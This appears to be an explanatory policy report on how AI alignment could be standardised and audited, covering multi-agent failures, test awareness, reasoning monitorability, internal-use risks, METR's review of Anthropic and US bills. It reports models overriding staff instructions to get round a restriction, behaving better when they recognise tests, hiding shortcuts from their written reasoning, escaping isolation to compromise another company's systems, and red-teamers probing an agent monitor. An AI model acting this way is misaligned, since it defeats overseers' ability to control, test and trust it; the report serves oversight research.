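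This analysis can't prove the cause on its own, because teams that test their work may differ in other ways. The researchers' changes to the teams are better evidence. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases found to about 32 percentage points above an ordinary team's.

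In a third set of tests, agents were asked to write consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to getting around sanctions. Teams built on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent. There were some gaps between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models.

The study covers only Claude models, and its two programming tasks force a choice that real work may not require. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with little money might prefer the team's. Still, the study shows that testing one agent gives only weak evidence about how a team of nine will behave.

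Suppose the recruitment firm rebuilds its assistant as three agents. The first reads the CVs, the second scores them and the third writes the shortlist. The first agent might detect that two-column CVs come out half empty but pass them on anyway, because it isn't assigned to score them. The supplier's system card could be accurate and still not cover this failure. The firm would have to test the three agents together and make one of them responsible for checking the final shortlist.

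### Behaviour depends on context

The instructions in a model's context matter, as well as the number of agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including how often it starts risky behaviour on its own, but was slightly more likely to go along with a harmful system prompt. A buyer who looked only at the overall improvement could miss this result, which is relevant to the recruitment firm because the firm writes the system prompt.

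OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it followed a benchmark's published instructions instead, spent an hour finding a way round a restriction and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restriction, and a test with a shorter time limit would probably have shown nothing wrong.

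OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that at least some of the misalignment was closer to forgetting than to bad intent.

A general standard for alignment still seems possible despite these results. Nobody can test an AI in every context, but a standard can require the developer to state where its claim applies, test the AI there and test again when something changes. The recruitment assistant has one job, so the firm can test it on thousands of old applications with the instructions and tools that employers will use. European product law already works this way by tying requirements to a system's intended purpose.

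The reply is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent, whose users may give it any task. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that a developer also needs to release a model gradually, watch it closely and be able to withdraw it.

OpenAI followed this approach with the long-running model. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay was a useful but inexact check, because the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour.

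A standard could require all these steps, and an auditor could confirm that the company took them. But those requirements would apply to the company's process, and some of the evidence about the model would come from people already relying on it.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests in the right context can still mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. They warn that future models could use it to hide their tendencies during training or to evade oversight inside a company.

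Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of their tests, but if the model seldom suspects a test during real work, the rate there will be close to 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real rate.

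Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by changing the model's internal activity. A language model represents ideas as patterns of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find and weaken the pattern for an idea such as "this is a test". Anthropic reports, in a system card passage that Ivanov quotes in a forum post, that weakening one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention less often that it was being tested.

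Interfering with a model's internals might make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. To check this, Anthropic also weakened random patterns, which had a much smaller effect. The altered model misbehaved more than unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model's good results were therefore only partly due to recognising tests.

A standard could require a developer to report how often its model appears to recognise tests, and how the results change when researchers suppress that recognition. It could also require tests made from real work, which are harder to recognise. The methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) include simulated deployment, fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to make the model fail.

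The recruitment firm can easily do some of this by mixing its edited applications with the hundreds of real ones the model processes on an ordinary day. But the firm can't look inside the supplier's model. Even the supplier can suppress only the patterns it has found. Anthropic's other patterns for test recognition had little effect, and a model might recognise tests in a way that nobody has located yet.

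### What behaviour shows about aims

Even if a model never recognised a test, good results wouldn't show whether it aims to treat applicants fairly or only to score well. The two aims would lead to different behaviour only where treating applicants unfairly earned a higher score.

Bad behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has harmful goals. The agents in the sepsis teams could each have been following their instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its task can also do harm. The remedy depends on the cause. If agents neglect a problem because none of them is responsible for it, the developer can put one of them in charge, but this wouldn't be a good way to fix an agent whose goal was to leave the patients untreated.

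Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, but only if the model keeps writing such plans down. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning can be good evidence about one model and poor evidence about another, depending on how the developer trained them. An assessor applying a standard would therefore need to know about the training before deciding how much weight to give the reasoning.

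Developers can at least measure how informative a model's reasoning is, a quality OpenAI calls *monitorability*. OpenAI has published some of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report results for their own models, and it has added results to the system cards of several of its older models. If a standard adopted such tests, a buyer could see whether a new model was harder to monitor than the one it replaced.

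There are also good reasons to leave a system's aims out of a standard altogether. An unfair rejection harms an applicant whatever caused it, and most product standards work well with requirements on behaviour alone. The recruitment assistant can do little more than suggest whom to interview. If recruiters check its suggestions and the firm compares results across groups, the assistant's aims may never make a practical difference.

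This argument depends on people being able to see and correct the behaviour. It works for a shortlist, which the firm can compare with others next week, but less well for a model that writes most of its developer's software, perhaps including the software that monitors the model. A single rare act by such a model could matter, and the developer may get no chance to learn from it. A developer that can't show that the model has good aims then has to rely on its safeguards.

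### Risks before release

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply once a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. This timing makes sense for a recruitment assistant, which has little chance to harm applicants before an employer uses it. A frontier model can do harm earlier, during training or when only the developer's staff are using it.

日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for controlling models more strictly during research than after release. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on one mathematical problem. Models in training also take many actions that no person reviews individually. A result for a team of nine agents may not hold for 10,000, and a system card released with the finished product comes too late to help during research.

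During internal tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. The outside company had bought nothing, so a rule that took effect only at sale would not have protected it.

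Developers' own frameworks differ on when a developer's duties begin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the EU AI Act, applies its risk process to released models. It includes internal use in only some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

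Certifying a model that changes every day may make little sense, because a test result for Monday's weights may be wrong by Friday. This is less of a problem when assessing the isolation and monitoring around the model, which change more slowly, though the developer would have to test them again whenever the model became much more capable.

An organisational standard can cover training and internal use more easily than a product standard can. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover both if the company includes them in its scope. An auditor could then check that the safety review happened before staff received the model, and that the people responsible had the test results.

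Outsiders otherwise depend on what a company chooses to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme announced in September, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The reports are valuable because they describe what models did in actual use and training, but a buyer can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the models carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. Outside review is only beginning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

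Some requirements for this stage could be as definite as those for a household appliance. When a model in training made unauthorised contact with an outside service on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞. A person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A standard could set a maximum for each of these times, and an assessor could measure them in a drill without knowing anything about the model's aims.

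## Proposals to audit frontier developers, models and deployments

Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI developer before it releases a model, and several groups want independent audits. They disagree about whether auditors should examine the company, its models or the products people build on them.

### Three layers of audit

The layered view comes from *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). Earlier AI audits had mostly checked particular applications, such as recruitment tools, against requirements for their sector. That suited a tool made by one company for one job. But one company trains a language model and many others adapt it, so its risks are hard to assess without knowing how people will use it. It is also unclear which company is responsible when a product does harm.

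Mökander and colleagues proposed a governance audit of the model's developer, a model audit after pre-training and before release, and an application audit of each product built on the model. Methods for all three already existed. The new claim was that the audits give meaningful assurance only if somebody coordinates them, so that the findings of each inform the others.

Suppose a governance audit finds that the supplier of the recruitment firm's model kept poor records of the CVs in its training data. The model auditor would have a reason to test how the model treats unusual careers, and might report that it marks down applicants with career breaks. Whoever audits the recruitment assistant could start from that weakness, and the firm would know to test for it even if it had never thought of career breaks.

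The 2023 proposal left open who should do the auditing and how to ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Most later disagreement is about those two questions.

### The case for auditing the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit to audit. They want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including pursuit of the wrong goal), information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The contributors include staff of METR, Transluce, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which all do or sell this kind of work, so some contributors stand to gain from the proposal.

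Their main argument is about what they call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor reaches a correct finding about a part and treats it as a finding about the whole. An audit of the supplier's best-known chatbot, for instance, might miss a research model that staff use with much wider permissions. The supplier could also relax a filter after the audit without changing the model's weights. Components that are safe alone can be unsafe together, as with the teams of agents that left sepsis patients untreated. And a company might protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

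These are good reasons not to rely on a model test alone. But a reader can also be wrong to take a favourable verdict on a company as evidence about one of its models. Brundage and colleagues partly guard against this by asking auditors to list the assumptions under which their findings hold for the company as a whole.

Auditors would also look at the developer's computing hardware. If the records account for only 80% of the chips' working time, the auditors should ask about the other 20%, which might have gone to an undisclosed training run. PIP's certifier failed to compare purchases with output in this way.

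Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety classifiers on or off; a little internal information | Run their own tests on one system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Repeat some of the company's tests, look for models that hide their abilities, check that the released model is the audited one |
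| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models | Examine any area of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Rule out significant deception by the company |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

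The level describes how sure the auditors are, so auditors in an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. If companies start to advertise their level as they advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, buyers could easily assume that "AAL-3" means safer than "AAL-1", whatever the auditors found.

The proposal addresses the replacement of a model more directly than a management certificate does. Each finding would have conditions attached and would lapse automatically when any of them stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. When the supplier releases a new model, findings about the old one would lapse, but findings about who approves releases could stand.

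### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed Anthropic several times. Anthropic publishes *risk reports* in which it argues that its models' risks are acceptable. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the February report, in which Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

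METR then conducted a deeper review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They also had access to forecasts for a future model, according to a passage by METR that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

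*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and conversations. This was reasonable for its question, because testing a single model cannot show how fast a company is improving. METR needed information about a series of models, including those that only Anthropic's staff had used, and when staff got them.

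It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. Part of the evidence was an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

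METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. "Less than two" and "about two" both fairly describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

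METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

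METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it listed the subjects of that evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

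Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since a rival would want to know how to do AI research twice as fast. But readers still have to trust METR's estimate and Anthropic's judgement about what had to stay secret. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's review therefore had the interviews and internal data of an AAL-2 audit, but lacked some of the records and most of the testing.

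The terms of access differ between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. Another review, which went deeper, was published with redactions, so judging openness by the absence of redactions would rank the two in the wrong order.

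Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get employee-level access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers have company laptops and internal tools. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may state whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

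Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR acknowledges some of these ties. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

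METR has a fair answer on independence of judgement, since it took no payment from Anthropic for the review and has published conclusions the company is unlikely to have welcomed. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot refuse its supervisors access, whereas METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Assessing the product's safety case

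UL 4600 is a product standard. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving vehicles. The developer has to write a safety case for the vehicle, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence. The standard lists hazards and topics that the argument must address, but it doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

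A developer might claim that its vehicle detects pedestrians at night in time to stop. It would support the claim with test results and choose a measurement, such as the number of late detections per million kilometres, to check whether the claim stays true on the road. UL 4600 calls this measurement a *safety performance indicator*. If it goes above its limit, part of the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to find out why.

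The recruitment firm could write a safety case for its assistant in the same way. One claim might be that recruiters notice bad suggestions. To test this, the firm could add a few deliberately bad suggestions to each week's practice files and count how many the recruiters overrule. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm can check which claims in the safety case depended on the old model. It would need new evidence about career breaks, but might need only a quick check of its evidence that every shortlist leaves a log entry.

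A safety case is a more useful record than a certificate, but its quality depends on the people who write and check it. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can build a coherent argument around a lenient limit. The method also works best where the developer can describe the conditions of use. A self-driving taxi can keep to certain streets and stop in heavy snow, but a general-purpose agent has no comparable limits.

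In 2025 the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data or give harmful answers. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

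Quarterly testing suits software better than an annual visit. The link to insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to care about the result, since it must pay for the mistakes of the agents it covers. But insurance pays only for losses that someone can claim. A rejected applicant who never learns that the assistant misread a CV will not claim anything, so the insurer has little reason to test for that error. The same company writes the standard and profits from the insurance, and it may be tempted to make the certificate easy to get in order to grow.

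### What US law and bills examine

American lawmakers have mostly focused on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

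The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, taking its core from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The draft would also have applied to developers with revenue above $500 million, as ArcaMax reported.

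By 4 December there were three major proposals in Congress, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

| Law or bill | Main thing examined | Who examines it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer's framework, with a report for each new model | The developer | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Independent auditors, in the July version | Bill, since revised |
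| MONITOR Act | An advanced model, before release | The federal government | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer from inside, including work before release | Government evaluators placed in the company | Discussion draft |

The units overlap more than they appear to in the table, because all three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in making the model the unit, since a developer would need approval for each advanced release. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors would have less to measure a company against.

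None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

Supporters also disagree about who should do the audits. In a press release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues for a competitive market of verifiers because, he says, fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could assess five companies faster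 than a new industry could form, and it might be more independent. A known weakness of competition is that a developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one.

### What each kind of audit would miss

A company can pass an audit even if one of its models is faulty. METR could learn a good deal about the pace of Anthropic's research without running an unreleased model, but it could not have found out whether such a model lied to its users. This problem is most serious for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which may include no testing. It is less serious for the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, which test models even at the lowest level but take much longer.

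Approving a model before release does not address what happens before the approval or after it. METR evaluates models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but it argued in January 2025 that such testing is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. After release, a recruitment firm using the model might add an instruction to favour candidates with unbroken employment, and the approval would not cover the results.

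The Institute for Security and Technology notes that requiring approval before release is effective only to the extent that the responsible agency can keep pace with new models. An agency with too few testers would have to delay releases or approve models without adequate testing, and companies would press for approval.

Auditing deployments avoids both problems, because the auditor sees the assistant as recruiters use it. But by then the assistant may already have turned applicants away, and there are far too many products to audit them all. If 20,000 firms each built a consequential product on one supplier's model, and each audit took ten working days, the audits would take 200,000 working days, or about 900 auditors working for a year. By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic took less than 30 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five developers would need about 12 full-time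 people.

### Combining the audits

Given the numbers, a few auditors could closely examine every frontier developer and its main models. Auditors could reserve full product audits for uses where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, while other firms run standard tests themselves and keep the results for inspection. Recruitment is a borderline case because each rejection is a modest harm, but one flawed assistant can cause thousands of them.

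Some useful audits are small. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since patched those that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified this. A regulator could order a test of this size after an incident without reopening the whole audit. The regulator could also ask several companies the same question at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that did this for the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

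Combining audits costs money and also raises the risk of leaks, because every auditor with deep access could expose secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors may also assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part, much as the coding agents did in the sepsis task. Mökander and colleagues' scheme needs someone to take responsibility for the combined result, but none of the American proposals clearly assigns that responsibility for a product built on another company's model.

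Suppose the audits were in place when the recruitment firm's supplier released its next model. The supplier's model auditor would test it and tell the firms that build on it what had changed. The firm's findings on career breaks would no longer apply until it repeated its tests, but the findings on how the supplier approves releases would still apply. The firm might then have to wait weeks for an available auditor to check its results, and it would need the supplier to keep the old model running until then.
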